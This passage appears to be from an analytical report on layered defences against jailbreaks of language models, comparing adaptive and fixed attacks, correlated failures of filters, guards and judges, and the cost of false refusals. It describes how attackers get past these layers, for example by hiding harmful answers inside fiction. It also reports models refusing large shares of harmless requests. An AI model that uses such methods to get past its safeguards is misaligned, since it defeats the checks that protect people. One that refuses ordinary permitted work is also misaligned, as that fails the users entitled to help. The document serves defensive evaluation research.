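A developer who tested Qwen only on the fixed prompts would expect attackers to get past the layered defence on about one goal in ten. With ten attempts, the adaptive attacker achieved nearly half of the goals. The attack success rate was still lowest with the layered defence on both models, although on Llama its 4.7-percentage-point lead over the reminder alone could be due to chance.

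Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that fixed prompts overstate the protection. This is clearly true of the share of attacks that still succeed against the defended models, but attacks on the undefended models also succeeded much more often when the attacker had more attempts. Compared with no added defence, the two layers reduced attack success on Qwen by 71% on fixed prompts and by 39% when the attacker had ten attempts. On Llama, the reduction fell only from 82% to 75%.

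The difference may come from the models' judgement, since each model reviews its own answers. A shop using this defence would have to test it on its own assistant, because a good result on another model is weak evidence that the shop's assistant can recognise a harmful reply.

### A ranking that changed

On Llama, fixed prompts succeeded slightly less often against the markers (7.0%) than against the reminder (8.0%). But an attacker with ten attempts succeeded almost twice as often against the markers (31.3%) as against the reminder (16.3%).

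The fixed test failed to detect a large difference between the defences. The gap it found was one percentage point, or three goals out of 300, which is too small to count as ranking them wrongly. But a developer choosing between them might easily have picked the markers, which also caused fewer false refusals.

Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can argue a model out of treating a message as mere text, but has less to argue against in a safety reminder. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't explain why the two defences were about equally weak on Qwen.

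### More attempts or better information

An attacker with ten attempts might succeed more often because it learns from the replies or just because it keeps trying. To separate these effects, Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack on Qwen for 100 of the goals, hiding the replies and telling the attacker only that each attempt had failed.

| Attack on Qwen, 100 goals | No added defence | Both layers |
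|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 33 | 11 |
| Ten attempts, replies hidden | 70 | 41 |
| Ten attempts, replies visible | 72 | 48 |

Most of the increase remained when the attacker could not see the replies. The attacker's first attempts had also succeeded about as often as the fixed prompts, within seven points. The attacker seems to have gained mainly from trying different prompts, so making the refusals less informative would probably not help much.

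Reading the replies may still help an attacker get past the layered defence. The difference between 41 and 48 goals is not statistically significant, but with only 100 goals the test could easily miss a real effect of that size. The attacker was a small model that could see only its last six attempts, with each reply cut to 500 characters. A stronger attacker might learn more from the same replies.

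The outcome for any one goal also depends partly on chance. When the researchers repeated the visible-reply attack with a new random seed, the totals were again 72 and 48, but about a quarter of the goals had a different outcome. A shop that tested one important secret only once could therefore get a very misleading result, even though the overall rate was stable.

### What the layers contributed and cost

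The researchers kept the answers that the self-review blocked, so they could calculate the success rate without that step. On the fixed prompts, attacks on Qwen would have succeeded 18.3% of the time with hardening alone. The rate with the markers alone was 20.3%, so adding the reminder lowered it by only about two points. The self-review then lowered the rate from 18.3% to 9.7% on Qwen and from 6.0% to 4.0% on Llama.

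These figures don't show how much each layer contributed over ten attempts, because an attacker facing only hardened requests would have received different replies and written different prompts.

Hardening caused most of the false refusals. The self-review accounted for only 16 of the 49 harmless questions that the layered defence refused on Qwen, and four of the 64 on Llama. Using the self-review without hardening might therefore be a compromise with fewer false refusals, but Bayoumi and colleagues did not test it. The harmless questions were designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary customers would probably receive far fewer refusals.

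On 200 harmful questions written to match the harmless ones, the two layers raised refusals by only 1.5 percentage points on each model, a difference that could be due to chance. The defence made both models more likely to refuse harmless questions but did not clearly improve their refusal of plain harmful ones, most of which they already refused without it.

### The cost of hardening only suspicious requests

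Bayoumi and colleagues originally tried to avoid altering harmless requests. A classifier checked each message first, and the software changed only those the classifier flagged as risky.

The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, which then reached the model with no added defence. These made up 39% of the requests but 73% of the successful attacks. The researchers abandoned the design, applied both layers to every request, and accepted more false refusals as a result.

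The first stage of Anthropic's classifiers, which uses little compute, has the same potential weakness, although it can be much more sensitive. A first stage can safely reduce the next stage's work only if it catches nearly every attack.

### Why saved attacks are not enough

The researchers collected 664 attacks that succeeded against a defended model. Other developers could add these to a fixed test, but only 7% of the attacks that succeeded against a defended Qwen also worked when tried once on Llama with the same defence. A developer who tested Llama only with attacks saved from Qwen would overestimate its security, because new attacks written for Llama would succeed more often.

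New attacks also take little compute when the models are small. Each goal took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card, and the eight full attack runs took about 165 hours in total. Bayoumi and colleagues describe their success rates as lower bounds, because a determined attacker would not stop after ten attempts.

Their results can't be compared directly with Luo and Han's much lower residual rates. Luo and Han used separate guard models, which may be better at recognising harm than a small model reviewing its own answer, but their attacks were not designed to get past those guards. Attacks aimed at whole pipelines have succeeded, as Alotaibi and Ahmed note in their review of earlier work.

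The New Brunswick study also doesn't report attack success by family. Its attacking model was free to use a plea, a character or an invented scene, so the 45.0% doesn't show which of these the layers failed to stop.

### A test of all three families

A better test would attack one complete defence with persuasion, role-play and virtualisation separately. The defence could consist of an open model with ordinary safety training, a summariser that rewrites the request, and an exchange classifier that checks the answer. Testers would run the model without the summariser or classifier, with each one alone, and with both.

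The testers would define the jailbreak families before writing any prompts, much as MLCommons (2026) starts from a taxonomy in its method for testing single-prompt jailbreaks. They would then use five kinds of prompt for each of 300 clearly harmful goals: the plain request, repeated as a baseline; matched persuasion, role-play and virtualisation prompts; and prompts that may combine these families.

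Each kind would get ten attempts per goal. The testers would record the first successful attempt for each goal, so that one run gives the success rate within any number of attempts from one to ten. The judge would read the plain goal and the final answer, without the story or argument around the request, and people would check a sample of its decisions for each family and each defence.

The test should give three attackers the same goals. The first would use fixed prompts written for the undefended model. The second would revise its prompts after reading the defended model's replies, without knowing how the defence works. The third could also revise its prompts this way, but would know what each layer does and could try prompts on a copy of the classifier up to a fixed number of times. A separate model would check every draft prompt before sending it and return any that used a different jailbreak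 family from the one assigned. Otherwise an attacker told to use persuasion might switch to role-play, and the results would again mix the two.

False refusals need the same treatment. A customer might plead for advice about a chilli allergy, ask Old Marta how to store an open jar, or ask what colour the painted walls are. Blocking most harmless role-play is a serious drawback, even if few role-play attacks succeed. A combined score can hide this. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, measures how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, but a shop would need the two results separately for each family.

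At the New Brunswick study's speed, running five kinds of attack on 300 goals would take about 100 hours for each version of the defence and each adaptive attacker. Testing four versions against two attackers would therefore take about 800 hours, or roughly a month on one graphics card, plus the time needed to run the extra layers. A measured success rate of 10% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 7–14%, so the test could detect large differences between kinds of attack but not small ones.

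Suppose that, without added layers, persuasion succeeds on 10% of goals and virtualisation on 40%, so the model's resistance to persuasion does not extend to virtualisation. If both layers together reduce these rates to 4% and 5%, they have compensated for the model's weakness against virtualisation. If the rates fall to 1% and 35% instead, the layers have mainly strengthened the defence where it was already strong, and averaging the two rates would make this hard to see.

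Testers could then repeat all the tests on a copy of the model trained against persuasion and on a control copy trained on plain requests. This would test transfer in the model itself and show whether any extra protection from the training still matters once the filters are in place.

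## Whether the layers fail on the same attacks

Layered defences depend on the premise that one layer will catch what another misses. A diagram in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an attack gets through only where the holes line up. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) recommends stacking defences because their mistakes are likely to be uncorrelated. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, nobody had measured whether any pair of safeguards around a language model makes uncorrelated mistakes.

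How much protection layering adds depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single technique would.

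### What correlation does to the residual

Suppose an attack gets past one layer with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂. Let b₁ be 1 when the attack passes the first layer and 0 otherwise, and define b₂ the same way for the second. The product b₁b₂ is 1 only when the attack passes both layers, so the probability of passing both is the average of b₁b₂.

The average of a product is the product of the averages, p₁p₂, plus the covariance, which measures how far the two variables move together. The covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This gives

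residual = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each layer misses 20% of attacks and the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and the residual is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If ρ is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.16, or 8 percentage points, and the residual is 12%. The second layer then still stops 40% of the attacks that pass the first, compared with 80% when ρ is 0 and none when ρ is 1.

The formula assumes that both layers receive the same input, so it doesn't apply directly when one layer, such as a summariser, rewrites the message for the next.

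### Shared goals, shared prompts and the whole defence

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that researchers have confused three quantities, each of which needs its own experiment.

| Quantity | What the tester does | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Attacks each layer separately, with new prompts for each | Whether the same goals are reachable past both layers |
| Co-failure | Sends the same prompts to both layers | Whether one prompt passes both |
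| Residual success rate | Attacks the assembled defence | What an attacker actually achieves |

One customer might get a request for the recipe past the shop's request filter with a touching letter about a grandmother, and another might get the recipe past the answer filter by asking for it in code words. The filters share a vulnerability because each can fail to protect the recipe. But if the answer filter stops the letter and the request filter stops the code words, neither message passes both, so there is no co-failure. An attacker who tests the complete system may still find a third message that passes both filters.

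The password game that Pfister and colleagues built shows how much these quantities can differ. Everyone who reached the last level had already beaten a string search, a model-based check and a strict system prompt, each on its own level. Only 2.9% to 6.4% of them, depending on the chatbot's task, beat the last level, which combined all three. Some of the others may have lost interest, but the combination was clearly much harder to beat than any single defence.

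Pfister and colleagues also resubmitted the last prompt from each session to all three defences. All three defences blocked the same prompt in only 14.5% of cases, and each caught some that the others missed. This is good evidence for layering against human attackers. However, a session's last prompt is often the one that worked, so the sample probably includes many that had already beaten at least one defence, which would lower the overlap.

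### Seven layers around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities for a defence with seven added layers. Their main model was Vicuna-7B, and they repeated the measurements on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. Both are small models from 2023. The attacks covered 100 harmful goals.

The main attack was a genetic search that surrounded each request with sentences from a fixed set of 30. It mixed and altered the combinations over 30 generations, keeping those most likely to make the model begin to comply. The search had information about which layer it was attacking. The researchers ran it three times with different random seeds, for 300 attempts per layer. In a second attack, a language model used each reply to revise its prompt. It tried a median of 24 prompts per goal, compared with 720 for the genetic search.

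| Added layer | Genetic search succeeded | Rewriting attack succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Filter for odd characters and fragments | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe on early activations | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Probe on middle activations | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Safety prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Vote over randomly altered copies | 65% | 19% | 20% |
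| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Five of the seven layers made no measurable difference to the genetic search. Each search against a layer had extra attempts because it started from the prompts found against the undefended model, so a success rate slightly above 74% doesn't mean that the layer helped the attacker.

The filter for improbable text blocked every prompt with an optimised string attached but none of the fluent prompts from the genetic search. The middle probe also blocked none of the fluent prompts, although it blocked 89% of plain harmful requests.

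### The correlation without any defence

A correlation between two layers is hard to interpret without a control, because an attack may succeed on the same goals whatever the defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore compared separate runs of the genetic search against the undefended model and found an average correlation of 0.620 between pairs of runs. These runs had no added layers, so the correlation must come from the goals, the model, the attack and the judge.

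The 15 pairs of layers that don't include the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. Only five pairs exceeded the control value of 0.620, by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind the control ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. No pair clearly failed together more often than two attacks on the undefended model succeeded together. Without the control, a developer might conclude from these correlations that the layers share serious weaknesses.

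The layers are still not independent. At a correlation of 0.6, two layers that each missed 20% of attacks would together let through about 14%. But the experiment gives no reason to attribute the correlation to the particular pairing of layers.

The guard model's correlations with the other layers were much lower, between 0.014 and 0.110, but these values don't by themselves show that it fails on different attacks. Two layers can't have a correlation near 1 if attacks succeed far more often against one than the other. Attacks had a 3% success rate against the guard and 72% against the filter for improbable text, so the highest possible correlation between the two was about 0.11. The measured correlation was 0.110, which means that nearly all of the few goals attackers reached past the guard were also reachable past the filter.

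On Llama 2, the control was too unstable to use. The genetic search succeeded on only about 15% of goals without added layers, and the correlation between runs varied from 0.171 to 0.504. The method works poorly on well-defended models because it needs enough successful attacks to compare.

### Easy and hard goals

Differences in difficulty alone can produce a correlation this large. Suppose attacks get past either layer 90% of the time for the easy half of an attacker's goals and 10% of the time for the hard half, and the two layers fail independently within each half.

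If two layers each fail 90% of the time on half the goals and 10% of the time on the other half, each has an overall failure rate of 50%. Both fail on 41% of goals (half of 0.9² plus half of 0.1²), compared with the 25% obtained by multiplying their overall rates. The correlation is (0.41 − 0.25) ÷ 0.25, or 0.64, even though the layers share no weakness except that the same goals are hard for both to defend.

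To estimate this effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted the model

log odds of success = (constant for the layer) + (difficulty of the goal).

If the layers shared only difficulty, the model predicts that the average correlation across the 15 pairs would be 0.487, which is 83% of the measured 0.585. A different method, which controls for how often each goal succeeded against the undefended model, attributes 71% of the correlation to difficulty. The share fell to 48% for the rewriting attack and to 34% on Llama 2, so developers can't assume it will be the same elsewhere.

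Layers that fail on the same attacks help an attacker whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If two layers share a blind spot, replacing one with a different kind of filter should help. If some goals are easy to achieve on the underlying model, the developer may do better to train the model to refuse those goals or add a filter written for them.

### Sending the same prompts to every layer

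To measure whether the layers fail on the same attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed sent every layer the 800 final prompts from all eight genetic searches. The failures of the filter for improbable text and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1, the worst possible value, because neither blocked a single prompt. For the same reason, each also had a correlation of 1 with the undefended model.

The number of prompts a layer blocks can also overstate its protection. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The filter for odd characters and fragments blocked 295, many of which would have succeeded without it. A co-failure test should therefore include the model without added layers. These results come from one run of the searches,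 so the variation between runs is unknown.

### Attacking the assembled defence

Developers who have tested each layer separately might predict the residual by counting the goals on which every layer failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this prediction by attacking the combined defence on Vicuna, again with the genetic search.

| Layers | Best single layer | Predicted residual | Measured residual |
|---|---|---|---|
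| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Both text filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle probe and safety prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Odd-fragment filter and vote over altered copies | 65% | 59% | 66% |

Results for the full defence don't show whether the layers fail on the same attacks, because the guard stopped nearly every attack. Without the guard, 57% of attacks succeeded against the six remaining layers, compared with the 47% predicted from the separate tests. The six layers together beat the best single layer by about seven percentage points, less than half the predicted improvement. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone.

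On Llama 2, the same six layers left 6.3%, compared with a prediction of 1.3%. The safety prompt alone had left 5.3%.

Chance in the attack could explain much of the gap, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to layers interacting in ways that separate tests can't detect. Interaction may also contribute. Putting the undefended success rate of 74% and the control correlation of 0.620 into the formula shows that two separate undefended runs would both succeed on about 67% of goals. A tester who mistook those runs for two layers would predict 67% and then measure 74%, a seven-point gap with no layers present. The four real pairs had gaps of seven to nine points.

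The reason is that the prediction excludes a goal if the attack happens to fail in any one of the separate tests. Each extra layer adds another chance of that, while an attacker facing the assembled defence needs to succeed only once. The prediction is too optimistic under either explanation.

The same method would have made the opposite error in the password game. It would have predicted that every player at the last level would win, because each had already beaten all three defences separately.

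### A guard that depends on the attacker

The genetic search succeeded against the guard model only 3% of the time, which made the guard look indispensable. The rewriting attack succeeded against it 19% of the time with about one thirtieth as many prompts. Of the 64 attempts that succeeded against the guard under either attack, 55 succeeded only under the rewriting attack and six only under the genetic search.

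A likely explanation is that the genetic search surrounds a request with stock sentences that the guard recognises as a jailbreak, while the rewriting model changes the request itself until it looks harmless. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the rewriting attempts still failed against the guard. But 78% failed without any added layer, so the guard may have contributed very little. Its contribution is hard to determine because attacks on defended models were given extra search.

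The safety prompt had the reverse result, doing nothing against the genetic search but reducing the rewriting attack's success from 22% to 7%, the lowest rate of any layer. A developer who tested only with the genetic search would keep the guard and discard the safety prompt, while one who tested only with the rewriting attack might do the opposite. The researchers did not pair these two layers, although they seem the most promising combination because they failed under different attacks.

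Luo and Han's request and exchange guards also had different weaknesses. Which layers complement each other depends on the attacks tested, and correlations measured under one attack may not hold under another.

### How judge errors enter the correlation

The judge labels every result in these experiments, so its mistakes can look like properties of the layers. Two layers will seem more alike than they are if the judge makes the same mistake about a goal every time, and less alike if its mistakes are random.

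Random mistakes by the judge also distort the comparison between predicted and measured residuals. Suppose two layers both fail on the same 50 of 100 goals, and the judge recognises 70% of harmful answers. When the layers are tested separately, a goal counts as defeating both only if the judge recognises a harmful answer in each test, so only about 25 of the 50 goals appear to do so. When the assembled defence is tested, the judge has to recognise only one harmful answer per goal, so 35 of the 50 appear to defeat it.

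Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their judge, given the same prompt twice, changed its verdict on 4.7% of pairs. Two layers that returned identical answers could therefore have received different labels. To prevent this, they graded each distinct answer five times and used the majority label wherever that answer appeared. Two sets of verdicts from the same judge on identical answers had an average correlation of 0.926, so most of the variation between attack runs came from the attack.

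The judge also declined to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly from successful attacks. A second judge marked 167 of these as harmful. Counting all 240 as safe would have lowered the measured success rate by seven to nine percentage points for most layers.

One of the two researchers then labelled 618 answers, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged 69% of the answers the researcher labelled harmful, and 85% of the answers it flagged were also harmful according to the researcher. With the human labels, the control correlation fell slightly, to 0.594, and no pair of layers that excluded the guard had a higher correlation. The main result still held, though a single annotator is a limited check.

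Other judges can be much worse, and in different directions. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers:

| Judge | Harmful answers found | Flagged answers that were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained for the task | 97.4% | 83.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% |

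The last three are small general-purpose chat models with a short grading instruction, which Gao didn't tune. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, almost any defence would appear to work, and the judge would record too few failures to measure a correlation. Gao suggests multiplying the success rate by the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful, which corrects for false alarms but not for successful attacks the judge missed.

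### False refusals in the assembled defence

Overlap between layers is an advantage when the request is harmless. If any layer can block a request, the false refusal rate for independent layers is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ),

where each f is one layer's false refusal rate. For the seven layers on Vicuna, this gives 81% on 100 harmless prompts written to match the harmful ones. The layers tended to refuse the same prompts, however, so only 60% of the prompts drew a refusal from at least one layer in the separate tests.

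The assembled defence refused 83%, more than the predicted 60%, including 23 prompts that no layer had refused alone. Two of the layers, the safety prompt and the vote over altered copies, change how the model answers instead of simply blocking a message. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that these two layers together caused refusals that neither caused separately.

The assembled defence did even worse on 400 harmless prompts from another collection, refusing 398 of them, whereas Vicuna alone had refused 16%. Both sets contain prompts that resemble harmful ones, so the defence would have refused ordinary customers less often.

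### Rules and models that check an agent's actions

The layers around Vicuna mostly examine the same model or the text it receives. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether two very different kinds of check fail more independently. Both protect computer systems from AI agents, which can run commands as well as write answers. For instance, before an agent deletes a database, a check examines the proposed command and may stop it.

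Yang used 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that search for dangerous patterns in the text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Misses by each alone | Predicted joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

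The rules and the model missed almost exactly as many of the same actions as would be expected if their failures were independent. The two models missed nearly five times as many of the same actions as would be expected under independence, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43.

Yang converts these results into an effective number of independent layers:

effective layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates).

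Combining the rules with the model was equivalent to about 2.1 layers, while combining the two models was equivalent to only 1.3. Choosing models from different companies barely helped. Pairs with a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek were equivalent to 1.3 to 1.4 layers.

Other evidence also suggests that model-based checks share mistakes. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did little better than chance overall, and one judge's accuracy fell to 17% on answers that all the others got wrong. Anthropic found that the errors of a probe and a text classifier overlapped less than those of two text classifiers.

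Yang's result is encouraging for a shop that wants to combine a model-based filter with a simple rule, such as one that blocks any reply with quantities of chillies and vinegar. But the rules in Yang's test had an advantage, because developers had tuned them on one of the three collections of actions and patched them after failures on another. On the third, which covers areas such as cloud systems that the rules weren't written for, they missed 52.9% of dangerous actions, so even if they failed independently of a model-based filter, they would let through about half of the dangerous actions it missed.

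Yang could not establish that the rules and models were independent either. The correlations were near zero, but most tests were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. On another research team's collection of risky scripts, where every check missed most cases, the rules and models were only about midway between independence and complete overlap.

Improving one check also doesn't necessarily improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud systems reduced the rule layer's misses by 20%, but at least one of three model judges had already stopped every additional case the new rules caught.

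How Yang counted misses also affected the results. One model often sent dangerous actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. The 9.8% figure is the relevant one for a shop with nobody available to review messages.

Yang's test had no adaptive attacker, which is the biggest difference from the seven-layer experiment. Someone who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them, just as the genetic search produced prompts that the text filters never blocked. If an attacker can always get past the rules, the rules add no protection against that attacker, even if their failures have a low correlation with the models' failures.

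### Persuasion, role-play and virtualisation

Neither study reports results by family of jailbreak. The genetic search relied on stock framing sentences, and the rewriting model could change a request in any way, so the guard's 3% and 19% can't be attributed to persuasion, role-play or virtualisation. Yang's checks screened proposed commands, with no customer using persuasion or virtualisation. The seven-layer experiment also used only single messages, so it didn't test persuasion that develops over a conversation.

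Fiction might get past several layers at once. Gao took harmful answers that each judge had correctly flagged and presented them as part of a story, without changing the harmful text. The three chat models changed their verdicts on 41% to 60% of these answers, although two of the samples were small. The classifier trained for the task changed its verdict on only 1.5%. If an invented scene persuades the shop's assistant to give away the recipe as part of that scene, a chat model that checks the reply may let it through too.

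With matched prompts, testers could calculate the correlation for each family separately. Suppose two layers each miss 20% of attacks in every family, with a ρ of 0.1 for persuasion and 0.7 for virtualisation. Each layer tested alone would look equally good against both families, but together they would let through 5.6% of the persuasion attacks and 15.2% of the virtualisation attacks.

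## When adding layers is justified

Knowing how often two layers fail together doesn't settle whether the second is worth having. A filter might halve the residual success rate and still be a bad choice for the sauce shop, if it turns away hundreds of customers to protect a recipe worth very little. The case for adding a layer rests on five premises:

1. No single layer covers every family of attack.
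2. The new layer stops some attacks that the existing layers let through.
3. Users and the developer can bear its false refusals and computing cost.
4. The remaining risk is acceptable, given the harm at stake.
5. The tests resemble the attackers that the system will face.

Premises 1 to 3 concern whether to add the layer, and premise 4 concerns whether to release the system afterwards. A layer can be worth adding even if the system is still too dangerous to release. Premise 5 matters to all the others because they depend on test results.

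### Whether one good layer is enough

Some single layers have done almost as well as a stack. On its own, the guard model around Vicuna cut the genetic search's success rate to 3%, and Zeng and colleagues' summariser stopped every fictional template they tried. A developer could reasonably argue that the money for a second layer would be better spent on improving the first.

But each of these results comes from one kind of attack, and the guard did much worse when a language model rewrote the requests. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic says it suspects that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic had an interest in saying this because it was defending a product the government had just restricted, but the test results agree with its view.

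Even if Premise 1 is true, some models may not need more layers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an "inability safety case", in which tests indicate that a model lacks the skill to help with a severe harm. A developer who can establish this has much less need for filters against that harm. The largest developers are losing the ability to make this case. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of its high-risk threshold, and notes that Anthropic had already switched on stronger protections.

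### Whether a layer has to stop something new

Premise 2 is often false. Five of the seven layers around Vicuna made no measurable difference to the genetic search. Testers can check it by attacking the full defence with and without the new layer.

However, requiring each layer to stop extra attacks in tests may be too strict. A car's emergency brake is worth having even though it does nothing on most journeys. Defences can also fail suddenly. A software error once let Anthropic's system keep sending text after its answer filter had raised an alarm, and one-shot persuasion worked about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. A layer that stopped nothing extra in one month's tests might be the only one working a few months later.

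This is a good reason to keep some redundant layers, but only those that would work alone. Testers can identify these by switching off the main layer and repeating the attacks. A request filter that then stops 80% of them is a useful backup. The filter for improbable text would be no use as a backup against the genetic search's fluent prompts, because it blocked none of them.

### One million requests

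False refusals matter a great deal because harmful requests are usually rare. Suppose an assistant receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Suppose also that a lenient filter stops 90 of the harmful requests and blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones, about the share of real traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged, while a strict filter stops 99 of the harmful requests and blocks 10% of the harmless ones.

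| | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 500 | 99,990 |
| Harmful requests stopped | 90 | 99 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 15% | 0.1% |

The strict filter stops nine more harmful requests and blocks 99,490 more harmless ones, or about 11,000 for each extra harmful request. It is worth using if

harm from one harmful request > 11,000 × cost of one false refusal.

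If a false refusal costs ten cents in lost business and patience, the harm has to exceed $1,100 to justify the strict filter. Most misuse of a general assistant, such as a rude poem or a school essay, does far less harm than that. But a request with a one in 100,000 chance of contributing to $1 billion of damage has an expected harm of $10,000, which is well above the threshold.

This calculation still overstates the filter's benefit, because the model itself would have refused some of those nine requests. If safety training stops 90% of them, the strict filter prevents only 0.9 harmful answers on average, with about 110,000 false refusals for each one prevented. A harmful answer would now have to do more than $11,000 of harm to justify the filter, so the $10,000 request no longer does. A developer can't judge whether the false refusals are justified without knowing what the other layers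 already stop.

The result changes again if the filters act only on one dangerous subject. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests concern that subject, including all 100 harmful ones. The strict filter then blocks 990 harmless requests and the lenient one blocks five. Even after allowing for the model's own refusals, preventing each extra harmful answer causes about 1,100 false refusals, at a cost of $110. A strict filter can therefore suit a narrow, severe harm, but it would ruin an assistant if it covered every minor kind of misuse. The narrow filter also depends on recognising the subject, which a fictional scene may hide.

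Computing cost is easier to compare. If an answer costs one cent, a million answers cost $10,000. A filter that increases computing by 1% adds $100, and one that increases it by 24% adds $2,400. With the strict filter on all traffic, false refusals would cost about $10,000, far more than the computing for either filter.

Anthropic applies similar reasoning in its system card for Fable 5.1. It chose a wider safety margin than before because the model is better at hacking, which raises the expected harm of a harmful request that the filters miss. The company also says the updated filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch.

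### Who receives the false refusals

False refusals can fall mostly on one group, which an average doesn't show. If toxicologists send 1,000 of the million requests and receive all 500 of the lenient filter's false refusals, the assistant refuses half of their requests and may hold up work on an antidote.

The Fable 5 launch drew complaints of this kind. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. On one programming benchmark, this happened with every task. This matters because outside testers provide some of the evidence that the public needs to judge a new model.

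Developers can reply that vetted users need not face the same filters. Anthropic offers versions of its models with fewer restrictions to approved security and biology professionals. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* also recommends such programs, with extra oversight where a developer relaxes the model's restrictions. But a program that admits few researchers does little for a student or a small laboratory, and each approved account is another that an attacker could steal or misuse.

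### Sending a request to a weaker model

Another way to reduce the cost of a false refusal is to have a weaker model answer instead. Fable 5's safeguards do this and notify the user. Anthropic justified this as a way to release the model quickly with deliberately broad filters, which it would narrow later. If a weaker answer reduces the cost of a false alarm from ten cents to two, the strict filter in the first calculation breaks even at a harm of $220 instead of $1,100.

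The routing has become more detailed since then. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2:

| Flagged request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 may answer |
| Dual-use biology and chemistry | Opus 5 may answer |
| Some work on building advanced AI models | Opus 5 may answer |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked, with no other model answering |

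The filters also scan files, search results and the model's stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch to the weaker model. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays with that model until the user changes it back. In some categories, Anthropic charges for a request even if the filter blocks it before the model writes anything. Anthropic says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, but users also pay for requests that are wrongly refused in those categories.

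Routing is safe only if the weaker model can be trusted with the request. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* found that one-shot persuasion worked about seven times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5, so a flagged request may go to a model that is much easier to persuade. Anthropic would reply that Opus 4.8 knows less about how to cause harm and has its own filters. That argument is reasonable for cyberattacks, where the danger depends on the model's skill, but it would be a poor one for the sauce recipe, which a weak assistant can reveal as completely as a strong one.

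Some of Fable 5's original restrictions were less visible. The system card described interventions that made the model less effective at helping to develop rival AI models. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) drew attention to them, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called them the damaging part of the safety story. Users can't report a false refusal they don't know about, so a hidden restriction also makes premise 3 much harder to check. Under Anthropic's current rules, requests for this kind of work lead to a visible switch.

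### How much remaining risk is acceptable

In June 2026, a disagreement over premise 4 led to a leading model being taken out of service. The US government learned of the bypass that Amazon researchers had found and imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its launch. Anthropic could not immediately verify users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

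Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to a recall, and that applying a recall standard that strict to every company would stop almost all new releases. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, then detect successful ones through monitoring. It keeps customer data from these models for 30 days for this monitoring. It said the combined measures made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already in use.

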